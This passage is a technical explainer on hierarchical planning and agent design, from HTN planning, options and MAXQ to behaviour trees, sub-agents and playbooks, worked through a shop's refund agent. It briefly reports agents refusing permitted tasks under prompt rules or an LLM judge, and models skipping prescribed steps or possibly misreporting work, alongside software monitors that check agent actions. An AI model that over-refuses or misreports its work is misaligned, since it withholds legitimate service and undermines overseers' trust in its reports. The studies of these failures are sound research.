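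An HTN planner looks for a way to carry out a task, while a STRIPS planner looks for a way to reach a goal. *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) gives the example of a round trip to New York, which is hard to state as a goal because the traveller ends up back at the start. Methods can also exclude unwanted routes to a goal. A planner that has to get someone to New York by car might send them to driving lessons first, unless the method for driving applies only to people who already have a licence. Likewise, a planner with all 60 of the shop's operations and the goal `refund_paid` might change the delivery date to make an order eligible for a refund, which an HTN planner could not do because no method includes that step.

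### What HTNs can express, and what that costs

Erol and colleagues proved that HTN planning is strictly more expressive than STRIPS-style planning. They compare the difference to that between context-free and regular languages. The solutions to a STRIPS problem always form a regular language, which a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. Such a machine cannot recognise every context-free language, because some contain pairs nested to any depth, like brackets. HTN methods can require this kind of nesting, for example that the agent close every case it opens, however many cases it opens inside one another.

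This extra power makes planning undecidable, so no program can determine for every HTN problem whether a plan exists. Erol and colleagues prove this by encoding the rules of two context-free grammars as methods. Symbols from the two grammars must alternate, and each symbol from one must match the next symbol from the other. A plan exists only if both grammars can produce the same string, which no program can always determine. The result holds even when no method has more than two subtasks. A search through all possible decompositions will eventually find a plan if there is one, but it may run forever if there isn't.

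Either of two restrictions makes the problem decidable. The designer can rank the tasks and let each method use only tasks of a lower rank, so that no task contains itself. Alternatively, the designer can put all subtasks in a fixed order, so that the steps of different tasks never interleave. The refund methods satisfy both restrictions. A system in which agents can call one another freely violates the first, so its designer should limit how deep the calls can go.

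*On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* adds a third approach, letting the planner insert tasks that no method calls for. For the shop, this would remove the main benefit of the methods, since the planner could again insert a change to the delivery date.

### What SHOP2 made practical

In practice, planners avoid most of this difficulty because people write methods that lead almost directly to a solution. *SHOP2* (Nau, Au and colleagues, 2011) describes a planner that works out the steps in the order the agent will carry them out, so the state of the world is available at every point in the plan. This makes it easy for a method's condition to include arithmetic or a call to another program, for instance to check whether an aircraft has enough fuel for a flight.

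At the 2002 International Planning Competition, SHOP2 solved 899 of 904 problems, more than any other planner. But TLPlan, which solved 894, has no task hierarchy. It uses hand-written rules to recognise and avoid bad states. Both planners relied on people's knowledge of the problems, so the competition is better evidence for the value of that knowledge than for the value of hierarchies in particular.

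Hand-written knowledge can also be wrong. At the previous competition, in 2000, the judges disqualified SHOP2's predecessor from two groups of problems. Its planning algorithm was correct, but its developers had made mistakes in describing those problems, so it produced invalid plans. For SHOP2, Nau and colleagues wrote a program to translate the official action definitions, then added the methods by hand.

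An incomplete hierarchy can still be useful. In *Search Complexities for HTN Planning*, Alford (2013) translated HTN methods into a form that a classical planner can use and found that even small, incomplete sets of methods could greatly improve the planner's performance. The refund agent could likewise have methods for broken items and plan its response to rarer complaints without them.

### Options: actions that last several steps

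Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, extended the standard model of reinforcement learning to actions of varying length, which they called options. An option has three parts:

- The initiation set I contains the states in which the agent may start the option.
- The policy π selects actions while the option is running.
- The termination condition β gives the probability that the option stops in each state.

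An option for opening a door, for example, can start wherever there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the handle, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops when the door is open. A single action is also an option, and it always stops after one step.

Let O(s) be the options available in state s. The best expected result from that state is

V\*(s) = max [ r(s, o) + Σ p(s, o, s′) × V\*(s′) ],

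where the maximum is over the options o in O(s) and the sum is over the states s′ in which o may stop. The term r(s, o) is the expected reward while the option runs. The term p(s, o, s′) combines the chance of stopping in s′ with a discount for the time taken:

p(s, o, s′) = Σ γ^k × P(o stops in s′ after k steps).

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, an option that always reaches a door in three steps has p = 0.9^3, or 0.729. If the door is worth 1 and there are no other rewards, the option is worth 0.729.

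Sutton and colleagues tested options on a grid of four rooms connected by doorways. The agent could move one cell at a time, and a third of its moves went in the wrong direction. Each room also had two options, one for taking the agent to each of its two doorways. The program calculated the value of every cell in repeated rounds, starting from the goal.

When the goal was in a doorway, single moves spread accurate values by only one cell per round. With the doorway options alone, the program had accurate values for every cell and an optimal plan after two rounds. Each round also took less computation, because the program considered two options per cell instead of four moves.

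When the goal was in the middle of a room, the program could not plan a way to it using only the doorway options, because they all stop at doorways. With both the doorway options and the small actions, it had a close approximation for every cell by the fourth round. Larger actions are therefore most useful when they end where the agent needs to go. Otherwise the agent also needs the small actions, just as the refund agent with two merged tools still needed `read_policy` for general questions.

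Sutton and colleagues also showed that an agent can do better if it doesn't have to finish every option. At each step, it switches to another option if choosing again has a higher value than continuing. If a customer writes that the kettle works after all, the refund agent should be able to stop assessing the claim.

### Hierarchical machines and MAXQ

An option in its basic form needs a complete policy, which may be hard to write. *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines* (Parr and Russell, 1997) lets the programmer write only part of the policy. The programmer describes each task as a finite-state machine, which may call other machines, and leaves some decisions open. The program learns how to make these decisions, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines by Leveraging Internal Transitions* (Bai and Russell, 2017) calls choice states. For example,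 a machine for refunds might fix the order of the lookups but leave open whether to offer a full or partial refund.

Dietterich (2008) gave the program even more freedom in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*. In MAXQ, the programmer specifies when each subtask ends, which endings are desirable, and which actions or smaller subtasks it may use, and the program learns how to do the subtask. A designer delegating work to a language model has the same range of choices, from an exact script, to a workflow with some open decisions, to a goal with a set of tools.

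MAXQ divides the value of a decision into two parts:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a).

Here, i is the current task, s is the state, and a is the subtask or action to do next. V(a, s) is the expected reward while doing a, and C(i, s, a) is the expected reward for completing the rest of i afterward.

In Dietterich's example, a taxi on a grid loses 1 point for every action and gains 20 for delivering its passenger. It has to drive one square, pick up the passenger, drive seven squares and put the passenger down. The whole task is called Root, and its first subtask, Get, is to fetch the passenger. Get takes two actions, so V is −2. The remaining eight actions cost 8 points and the delivery earns 20, so C is 12. This gives

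Q(Root, s, Get) = −2 + 12 = 10.

Because the two parts are separate, the taxi can learn to navigate once and use that skill both to fetch the passenger and to deliver them. It can also ignore the destination while fetching the passenger. When MAXQ could ignore irrelevant facts like this, it learned much faster than an ordinary learner with no hierarchy. Without this ability, it did no better than an algorithm based on Parr and Russell's machines, and sometimes did worse.

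### Best in every subtask, but not overall

A subtask that ignores the rest of the task can make choices that are bad for the whole. Dietterich illustrates this with a robot that has to leave one room by either of two doors and reach a goal in the next. From the upper door the goal is two moves away, and from the lower door it is six. Suppose that the robot starts three moves from the lower door and five from the upper one:

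| Door | Moves to leave the room | Moves from there to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Upper | 5 | 2 | 7 |

For the subtask "leave the room", the robot uses the lower door because it is closer. For "reach the goal", it then takes the shortest path from there. Each solution is the best for its subtask, but the robot makes two unnecessary moves. Dietterich calls such a result recursively optimal. A hierarchically optimal solution is the best one that the hierarchy permits, and here it uses the upper door.

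The programmer can correct this by adding a penalty of 2 for leaving by the upper door and 6 for leaving by the lower one. The totals for the first subtask are then 7 and 9, so the robot chooses the upper door. But the programmer has to know or guess these values, and the subtask becomes harder to reuse in another building.

The refund agent could have the same problem. If the shop tells a sub-agent to assess claims in as few calls as possible, the sub-agent may accept a claim without asking for a photo of the damage. This makes the assessment faster but delays the refund, because the employee who reviews the refund then has to write to the customer for the photo.

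A badly chosen stopping rule can even keep the robot from ever finishing. If the second subtask also ends when the robot leaves the second room, the robot may go back through the nearest door. The first subtask then sends it forward again, and the robot moves between the rooms forever. Similarly, two sub-agents could pass a customer's request back and forth forever if each counted handing it to the other as finishing its own job.

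### Brooks's objection to central planning

Hierarchies in robotics had to work in a world that changes while the robot is planning. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes the dominant design of the mid-1980s as three parts that ran in sequence. The first turned sensor data into a model of the world, the second made a plan from the model, and the third carried out the plan.

Rodney Brooks objected that robots also needed to be robust and easy to extend. In such a chain, every action depends on all the parts before it. If the model is wrong or out of date, the plan will be wrong too, and if the planner is slow, the robot can hit an obstacle before it reacts.

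*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986) proposed the subsumption architecture, which divides control by behaviour. The lowest layer keeps the robot from touching objects, the next makes it wander, and the third makes it explore. Each layer connects sensors to actions without a central plan. A higher layer can suppress the output of a lower one, but the lower layers keep running, so the robot can still avoid obstacles if the exploring layer fails.

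The objection also applies to language-model agents, whose model of the world is the conversation. It is another reason for the harness to check the conditions for `issue_refund` against the shop's records.

The refund agent still needs a plan, because a refund depends on records, promises and a fixed order of steps, so the agent can't simply react to the latest message. Brooks's robot wandered around a laboratory, while the highest of the eight levels he proposed included reasoning about how objects behave and changing plans accordingly. The direction of control also differs, since a higher layer in subsumption can override a lower one, but a shop does not want the model to override the refund limit.

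### Three layers and what each may decide

Three-layer architectures combine fast reactions with planning. Gat distinguishes the layers by their use of time. The controller reacts to current sensor readings, the sequencer remembers what has happened, and the deliberator predicts what may happen next. For the refund agent, the division could look like this:

| Layer | What it may decide in a robot | Equivalent in the refund agent |
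|---|---|---|
| Deliberator | Which plan to follow, such as a route | The model decides whether the customer wants a refund or a replacement |
| Sequencer | Which behaviour to start next, and what to do if one fails | Workflow code moves from the eligibility check to the payment |
| Controller | How to respond right now, such as braking | The tool's code rejects a refund larger than the price |

The fast layer can make small corrections without interpreting the plan or waiting for the slow layer to approve each one. In the refund agent, code should check whether €3,500 exceeds €35, and the model should work out what the customer wants.

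### Behaviour trees

A behaviour tree is a common way to write the middle layer. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017) defines it as a way to structure how an agent switches between tasks. Programmers first used behaviour trees in computer games. *Behavior Trees in Action* (2020) reports that the navigation software of ROS, the main open-source platform for robots, also uses them.

The leaves of the tree are actions and conditions. Each one reports success, failure or that it is still running. The nodes above them determine what happens next:

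- A sequence node runs its children in order and stops at the first failure. It succeeds only if all of them succeed.
- A fallback node also runs its children in order, but stops at the first success. It fails only if all of them fail.

This tree pays a refund once the agent has assessed the claim:

```text
Fallback
├── Sequence
│   ├── Is the order eligible?
│   ├── Fallback
│   │   ├── Is this refund already on record?
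│   │   └── issue_refund
│   └── notify_customer
└── hand_to_employee
```

If the order is not eligible, the sequence fails and the outer fallback passes the case to an employee. If the agent crashes after paying, the tree can start again from the top. The inner fallback finds the payment on record and skips `issue_refund`, and the sequence continues with the email.

The tree can restart safely because it checks the shop's records each time. Without the inner fallback, a restart would pay the customer twice. The model can still help inside a leaf, for example by writing the email, but it cannot change the order of the steps.

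### Sub-agents with narrow tools and typed results

A language model can also handle a whole branch of the task hierarchy. Typically, a coordinating agent divides the task among sub-agents, each working in its own context. The coordinator calls each sub-agent through a typed interface, as it would any other tool.

The shop could give a sub-agent called `assess_claim` the three lookup tools and leave the payment and email tools with the coordinator. A misleading customer message could still make the sub-agent reach the wrong conclusion, but the sub-agent could not pay anyone. It would return a result like this:

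```json
{
  "order_id": "R-048213",
  "eligible": true,
  "max_refund_cents": 3500,
  "check_record": "C-7718",
  "unresolved": []
}
```

The coordinator's context then holds these few lines instead of the full order and policy. The sub-agent is what Sutton and colleagues call an option. It starts when a complaint arrives, follows its own policy for choosing actions, and stops when it returns a result.

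### A controlled comparison of one agent and several

Many comparisons give a team of agents more computation than a single agent, so a better score may come from the extra work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, kept the tools, prompts and reasoning budget the same. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design. The five designs were:

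- a single agent
- independent agents, whose answers the software simply joined together
- a coordinator with sub-agents
- agents that debated with one another until they agreed
- a coordinator whose sub-agents could also talk to one another

The table compares the single agent with the coordinator and its sub-agents. The last column gives the relative change, so a rise from 35% to 63% counts as about 80%:

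| Benchmark | Tasks | Single agent | Coordinator | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 32% | 32% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench | Office work | 63% | 62% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 52% | 51% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line jobs | 34% | 28% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | −50.3% |

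Across the six benchmarks, the single agent had an unweighted average of 45.5%, and the systems with a coordinator had 43.9%, so delegation brought no general advantage. The coordinated systems also took an average of 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for the single agent, and had about a third as many successes per token.

The records of individual runs help explain the extremes. In one financial task, separate sub-agents studied news and regulation, company filings, and the effects on operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. A single agent had to cover these subjects one after another and did so in less depth. In PlanCraft, a single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the wall. In the multi-agent run, the coordinator assigned the recipe to one sub-agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two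 jobs were unnecessary because the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

On the financial task, all four multi-agent designs outperformed the single agent by at least 57%, including the design whose agents worked independently and never communicated. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from searching in several directions at once rather than from the coordinator. On PlanCraft, all four did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%.

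Part of the loss may come from the fixed budget, since each agent in a team had fewer steps than an agent working alone. Giving each agent more steps might reduce the loss, but it would cost more. The Terminal-Bench result is also uncertain, because each model attempted only 20 tasks with each design. The changes on Finance Agent and PlanCraft are much larger, and those benchmarks used at least 50 tasks.

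Kim and colleagues also expect additional agents to lower performance once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. This rule held for 15 of 16 model-benchmark pairings on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. However, the statistical effect behind the threshold is no longer significant when the analysis accounts for similarities between results from the same benchmark. With data from only six benchmarks, the 45% threshold is not a reliable cutoff, though it is a reason to test a single agent first.

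For the shop, the main gap in this study is that every design had the same tools, so it measures the effect of dividing the work but not of giving each sub-agent a smaller action set. The models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also more than a year old.

### When the shop should delegate

Handling a single refund is more like PlanCraft than financial analysis because the steps depend on one another. The lookups are also quick, and ordinary code can combine them, as `review_refund` does. A sub-agent would add turns and another opportunity for misunderstanding, so the shop has one agent handle the whole refund.

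Suppose instead that 40 customers report broken kettles in the same week and the shop wants to know why. One sub-agent can study the courier's records, another the warehouse's, and a third the supplier's. The three investigations hardly depend on one another, and none of the sub-agents needs to change anything.

Separate contexts can also reduce the total number of input tokens. Suppose a single agent needs 30 steps, starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions and adds 60,000 tokens of actions and results. It receives 930,000 input tokens by the earlier formula, T × Q + C × (T − 1)/2. If three sub-agents each take 10 steps and add 20,000 tokens, they receive 110,000 each, or 330,000 in all. A coordinator that reads three reports of 500 tokens adds about 5,500.

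The saving depends on dividing the task so that sub-agents don't repeat each other's work. If each sub-agent has to repeat the others' lookups and needs 20 steps and 40,000 tokens, the total rises to about 1,265,000 tokens, more than the single agent uses.

If the shop has a limited budget for strong models, it should probably use them for the sub-agents first. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models on BrowseComp-Plus, strong sub-agents with a weak coordinator did better than the reverse in all three model families. But on average, mixed teams with a coordinator still scored 12.6 percentage points below teams that used only the strong model.

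### Signs of a bad hierarchy

A coordinator has to summarize what it knows in a message, and it may leave out something the sub-agent needs. Suppose a customer bought a kettle and a set of mugs and writes, "Only the kettle is broken, I'm keeping the mugs." If the coordinator asks the sub-agent to "assess a refund for order R-048213", the sub-agent may approve a refund for everything. The shop can look for such omissions by comparing each instruction with the customer's original message. It can prevent many of them by giving the sub-agent that message and a typed argument that identifies the item.

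A single agent can also lose context, since it may overlook something earlier in a long conversation. Kim and colleagues found that the rate of such errors was 16% to 25% in the baseline and 8% with a coordinator, so a well-designed hierarchy can reduce lost context. The rate of misunderstandings and conflicts between agents was 1.8% with a simple coordinator but 12.4% when the sub-agents could also talk to one another, which is a reason to send results through one agent.

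Repeated work is easier to measure, because the shop can count how often two agents make the same call with the same arguments. If the coordinator calls `find_order` again after every assessment, either the sub-agent's result lacks a field the coordinator needs or the result is unreliable. Some repetition is useful as a check, but the designer should decide which facts need checking twice. The shop should remove any level that only rewords requests and passes them on, because it adds cost without making any decisions.

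Errors hidden in summaries are most dangerous for payments. If the eligibility check times out and the sub-agent reports `"eligible": true` anyway, the result matches its schema and the coordinator can't tell that anything went wrong. Suppose the sub-agent misreports 4% of checks. A coordinator that sees the original results and catches three quarters of the mistakes would reduce the error rate to 1%. If it sees only the summary, the rate may stay at 4%.

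The `check_record` field makes such errors detectable. Before paying, the code behind `issue_refund` looks up record C-7718 and confirms that it belongs to this order and contains a yes. If the sub-agents' reports list fewer failed calls than the tool logs, the sub-agents are leaving out information that the coordinator needs.

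## Writing playbooks for recurring tasks

Most requests the shop receives resemble ones it has handled before. An agent that works out the steps again for every broken kettle spends tokens on a problem the shop has already solved, and may solve it differently each time. A playbook gives the agent a written procedure to follow. The idea is older than language models, and so are its two main difficulties: deciding when to abandon a procedure and what to do if a step fails.

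### Plans as a filter

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) proposes that an agent commit to plans and use them to limit what it thinks about, because the world may change while it deliberates and make its reasoning out of date. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting only has to work out how to get there, and can ignore any option that would mean missing it.

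In their design, a compatibility filter compares each new option with the agent's existing plans. Compatible options go on to deliberation. An incompatible option does so only if it triggers the filter override, a list of conditions important enough to reopen a plan. The filter has to use much less computation than deliberation, so it may be "leaky" and let through some incompatible options, or "clogged" and block some compatible ones.

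An agent is cautious when it reconsiders its plan because of an incompatible option, and bold when it carries on. Bratman and colleagues illustrate both with Rosie, a robot that brings a new picture tube to repair a faulty screen:

| What Rosie finds | Reaction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast off | Reconsiders | Turning it up is much cheaper, so caution pays |
| Repairing the old tube would be slightly better | Reconsiders | The gain is smaller than the cost of deliberating |
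| The old tube will soon fail again anyway | Reconsiders | Rosie keeps its plan and has wasted time |
| A spare tube, worse than the one it brought | Carries on | Boldness pays |
| A slightly better spare, and time to compare | Carries on | Rosie misses a worthwhile improvement |
| A slightly better spare, but urgent work waiting | Carries on | Boldness pays |

An override can only be right on average, because getting every case right would require knowing the result of deliberation in advance. As with Minton's control rules, reconsidering is worthwhile only if its average benefit outweighs the effort it takes. By this test, the refund agent should interrupt any refund procedure for a message that the kettle gave someone an electric shock, but not for a remark about the kettle's colour.

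### How much commitment pays

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack tested agents' commitment to their plans in Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent carries tiles to holes while objects appear and disappear. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff had already used a simpler version to show that filtering can work. Pollack's experiment combined 14 levels of commitment with 11 rates of change and ran each combination 51 times. The boldest agent seldom reconsidered its plan before finishing it, and the most cautious one stopped to assess every change it noticed.

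The boldest agent had the higher average score at every rate of change, though the difference was not statistically significant in the slowest and fastest worlds. Its advantage grew and then shrank as the world sped up. In a slow world, the agent has few new options to filter out and plenty of time to consider them. In a very fast one, it can complete only a small share of the tasks, so each missed opportunity matters more.

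This supports having the refund agent finish its procedure unless something specific interrupts it. It doesn't show how many interruptions to allow, because an agent that misses a hole in Tileworld loses a few points, while one that pays the wrong customer loses money.

### The Procedural Reasoning System and AgentSpeak

Rao and Georgeff (1995) explain that the belief-desire-intention model suits agents that, like Rosie, can't deliberate for long. *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1987) describes a working version, the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which has a database of beliefs, a set of goals, a library of procedures and an interpreter that selects and runs them. Each procedure has an invocation condition, which specifies when it is useful, and a body made up of subgoals. The system can start on the first subgoal before it has decided how to achieve the later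 ones.

In one scenario, a robot assistant on a space station is fetching a wrench for an astronaut when it notices a warning light for one of the station's jets. The new belief activates the procedure for jet faults, which has a higher priority. The robot deals with the fault and then goes back to fetching the wrench.

AgentSpeak, a programming language for such agents, reduces a procedure to one line. Sardina and Padgham (2007), in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, write it as

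e : ψ ← P,

where e is the triggering event, ψ is the context condition and P is the body. The shop could have three plans for the event `broken_item`:

| Plan | Context condition | Body |
|---|---|---|
| A | The item cost less than €50 | `check_eligibility`, `issue_refund`, `notify_customer` |
| B | The shop has the customer's email address | Ask for a photo and wait for it, then do the same as plan A |
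| C | None | `hand_to_employee` |

Suppose that the shop has recently started to require photos for items above €30, but nobody has updated plan A. The interpreter handles the €35 kettle like this:

1. The customer's message creates the event `broken_item` for order R-048213.
2. The interpreter collects the plans for this event and tests their context conditions. All three apply.
3. It selects plan A and keeps B and C as alternatives.
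4. `check_eligibility` returns that the shop needs a photo. The agent may not pay yet, so plan A fails.
5. The interpreter tests the remaining conditions against the current facts and selects plan B. The agent asks for a photo, and the interpreter works on other events in the meantime.
6. The photo arrives, the check returns yes, and the agent pays the refund and emails the customer.

If plan B had failed too, the interpreter would have tried plan C. Once no applicable plan is left, the event itself fails.

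Switching plans does not undo the failed plan's actions. If the agent had issued the refund under plan A, and the plan then failed because the email bounced, the agent would move to plan B and ask for a photo of a kettle the shop had already refunded. The condition on `issue_refund` would prevent a second payment, but not the unnecessary request. Each alternative plan should therefore begin with a check of what is already on record.

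Agents also need a rule for when to give up on a goal. Sardina and Padgham describe an agent that goes to buy a can of soda to quench its thirst, but the shop has only bottled water. An AgentSpeak agent might give up on quenching its thirst altogether, and an agent in an earlier version of their own language might wait indefinitely for soda. In their revised language, the agent drops the subgoal of buying soda and buys water instead. Goals in this language have the form Goal(φs, P, φf), which means that the agent pursues the goal with procedure P, succeeds as soon as φs is true, and fails if φf becomes true. For a refund, φs could be "the refund is on record" and φf "the customer has withdrawn the request".

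### Playbooks for language models

The simplest playbook for a language model is a standard operating procedure in the system prompt. The model receives it in every conversation, even when the request doesn't need it.

A skill is a folder with a file called `SKILL.md`, which contains a name, a description and instructions. The folder may also hold scripts and templates. At first the model sees only the names and descriptions, and it opens a file when the description seems to fit the task. This keeps the prompt short. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) counted about two million published skills, including duplicates across sources, with a median length of about 1,200 tokens for the main file. Fifty files of that length would add 60,000 tokens to the prompt, while fifty descriptions of 50 tokens each plus one open file would add 3,700.

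The agent can also revise its playbook from experience. In *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), a generator attempts tasks, a reflector draws lessons from the attempts, and a curator adds the lessons to the playbook as short separate entries. This avoids repeated rewriting, in which a model gradually shortens the text and loses useful details.

A skill's description serves the same purpose as the event and context condition in an AgentSpeak plan, and its instructions correspond to the plan's body. The main difference is that in PRS, software tests the condition and runs the steps, while a language model reads both as text and may open the wrong file or skip a step in the right one.

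### Advice and enforcement

Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, measured how often this happens. They gave four models the same business procedures in two ways. One version put the whole procedure in the system prompt. In the other, a server released one step at a time and waited for the model to report on it before releasing the next. These are the results for 12 kinds of task, with changes in percentage points and an asterisk for statistically significant ones:

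| Model | Procedure followed, prompt → steps | Correct answers | Correct answers with procedure followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | +2.3 | +6.5* |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | −2.5* | +0.4 |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | −4.7* | −2.9* |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | −3.8* | −1.7 |

When models were given only the prompt, a correct answer was poor evidence that they had done the work. In a task to vet business customers, 31% to 49% of correct answers, depending on the model, came from runs that used fewer than half of the prescribed tools. Releasing the steps one at a time reduced this share to between 0% and 8%.

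The gains in the second column depend on a lenient measure, under which a model counted as following the procedure if it called at least half of the expected tools, in any order. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, the gains became losses for two models, with GLM 5 falling from 87% to 84% and Kimi K2.5 from 89% to 83%. Step-by-step delivery also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much and did badly on some procedures with many branches, where the model needed to look ahead. Accuracy in classifying videos fell by 21.6 points.

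The server controls when the model receives each instruction, but a model could still report a step that it hasn't done. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) tested a stricter method, in which software checks the agent's actions against a formal version of the procedure. On a set of simulated bank requests, the results were:

| Control | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
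|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 65% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 58% | 100% |
| Second model judges each call | 42% | 100% |
| Software checks each call | 70% | 100% |

The written procedure stopped the forbidden tasks but also made the agent refuse permitted ones. Across the seven kinds of organisation in the test, agents with the procedure in the prompt completed 64% of permitted tasks, and agents with a second model as judge completed only 24%. The test suits software checks unusually well, because every task came with its rules as a graph of constraints and numerical limits. A rule such as "apologise if the customer is upset" can't be written that way, so it can only be given to the agent as advice.

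### Skills written by people

Li and colleagues tested skills on 87 tasks in fields such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science, using 18 combinations of model and harness. Skills written by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The gains were largest in natural science (28.8 points) and much smaller in software engineering (11.6), where models have already learned more of the usual procedures.

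These averages are probably higher than a typical company would see, because Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that the benefit shrank as conditions became more realistic, and nearly disappeared in the hardest setting. Searching for skills and adapting them to the task recovered some of the benefit, and raised the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 57.7% to 65.5%.

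Skills made the results worse on 13 of the 87 tasks. In the runs that Li and colleagues examined, the skill prescribed an unnecessarily heavy method, replaced a better one that the model would otherwise have used, or sent the agent to a program it could not debug. Each of these skills described a single correct method without stating when it applied or offering a simpler alternative.

The longest skills, described as comprehensive, raised success by only 0.7 points, compared with 19.0 for compact skills and 21.5 for standard-length ones. Success rose by 10.1 points on tasks with four or more skills and by 18.0 on tasks with one, but these were different tasks and may have differed in other ways.

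Programming agents often receive a file of general instructions for a repository, usually called `AGENTS.md`. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen et al., 2026) found that such files tended to lower success rates and raised costs by more than 20%. The agents generally followed the instructions, which led them to explore and test more widely, and the unnecessary requirements made the tasks harder. The refund agent's playbooks should therefore leave out anything the model would do correctly without them.

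### Skills written by the agent

Bechard and colleagues let their terminal agent keep notes in a directory as it worked through the tasks on each of the three business platforms. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and decided for itself what to write down:

| Platform | Change in success | Cost per task without notes | Cost per task with notes | Skill files written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERPNext | +5.3 points | $0.46 | $0.35 | 25 |
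| ServiceNow | +3.4 points | $0.78 | $0.44 | 11 |
| GitLab | +1.6 points | $0.28 | $0.31 | 2 |

The gains in success amount to about 11, 11 and three more tasks, and could be due to chance. The 43.7% reduction in cost on ServiceNow is more striking. Once an agent had worked out how to file one incident report, it could reuse the method for the nine other variants of that task. On GitLab, which was already familiar to the model, there was little to learn and the cost rose slightly.

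The agent went through each platform's tasks once, in a fixed order, so the earlier it learned a skill, the more tasks that skill could help with. Bechard and colleagues therefore treat the figures as evidence that notes can help, not as estimates of how much they help.

Most of the text in these files described pitfalls, because the procedure itself was often a single request. According to one note, setting `so_required` to 1 in ERPNext allowed invoices without a sales order, the opposite of what the name suggests.

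Self-written skills did much worse in SkillsBench, where three agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with them than with no skills. Timing may explain the difference. The ServiceNow agent wrote down what it had learned by working on the platform and confirmed each procedure on a later task, whereas the SkillsBench agents had to write their skills before attempting the task. Some of those skills were confidently wrong, others were never opened, and writing them took effort away from the task.

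The shop can let its agent propose notes after it finishes a request, but an employee should approve each note before the agent uses it in other conversations. If the eligibility check wrongly skipped the photo requirement one afternoon, the agent might record that customers never need to send photos.

### A refund playbook with an exit

Li and colleagues suggest that every skill should state its limits, its expected cost and a simpler fallback. The shop's playbook for broken items could look like this:

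```markdown
---
name: refund-broken-item
description: For customers who report that an item arrived broken
  and want their money back. Not for replacements, wrong items
  or missing parcels.
---
The task is finished when the refund is on record and the customer
has a confirmation email.
```

1. Find the order with find_order. If the refund is already
   on record, go to step 4.
2. Call check_eligibility.
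   - Yes: go to step 3.
   - Photo needed: ask for one with notify_customer. Repeat
     this step when it arrives.
   - No: explain why with notify_customer, then stop.
3. Call issue_refund for the broken item only.
4. Confirm the refund with notify_customer, unless the
   customer already has a confirmation.

Leave this playbook and call hand_to_employee if:
- the item has hurt someone or could do so
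- the customer wants something other than a refund
- no photo arrives within seven days
- a result matches none of the lines above

Give the employee the order number, the last finished step
and whether the refund is on record.
```

The first exit is an override in Bratman's sense because it can interrupt the procedure at any step. The last exit covers unforeseen cases, which the agent would otherwise have to force into one of the three listed results or handle by improvising.

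The harness enforces only the payment condition, by rejecting `issue_refund` without a positive check. The rest of the playbook is advice, which the shop accepts for the wording of an email, but it would not rely on the playbook alone to keep the agent from paying twice.

### Stale steps and conflicting playbooks

The playbook doesn't mention the €30 limit for photos, because `check_eligibility` already applies it. Plan A in the earlier example contained its own copy of the limit, which went out of date when the shop changed the rule. Nobody would have noticed from the outcomes, because plan B ran instead and the customers still got their refunds. Anyone reading the logs would have seen plan A failing at the same step for every item between €30 and €50, starting on the day of the change.

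The shop can find most such faults if it records which playbook and step each call belongs to:

| Pattern in the logs | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| One step starts to fail on a particular day | A tool or a rule has changed |
| The agent often skips a step, with the same results | The step is unnecessary |
| Many requests leave by the exit after the same step | The playbook lacks a common case |
| The same request leads to different playbooks | Their descriptions overlap |

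Schabert and Peters found a fault of this kind in a customer-service procedure. Their records of individual steps showed that the model reached the rule for escalating a case before the rule for marking it as resolved, so it escalated cases it should have closed. A second agent used the records to put the rules in the right order in less than a minute. In the pilot runs, the new order reduced the gap between step-by-step delivery and the prompt version from 14 points to four.

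Hong (2026), in *From Anatomy to Smells*, compared published skill files with recommended practice and found at least one flaw in more than 99% of them. The flaws rarely disappeared in later versions. A departure from recommended practice doesn't necessarily make an agent fail, but the finding suggests that a playbook needs a named employee responsible for keeping it up to date.

Conflicts between playbooks are harder to see in a single run. If a parcel arrives late and the kettle inside is broken, the playbooks for broken items and late parcels may both seem to fit. The first leads to a refund and the second to a complaint to the courier. The shop can run each old request several times and count how often the agent opens each playbook. If the agent picks one 80% of the time and the other 20%, five runs have a 67% chance of showing both (1 − 0.8^5 − 0.2^5), and ten runs have an 89% chance.

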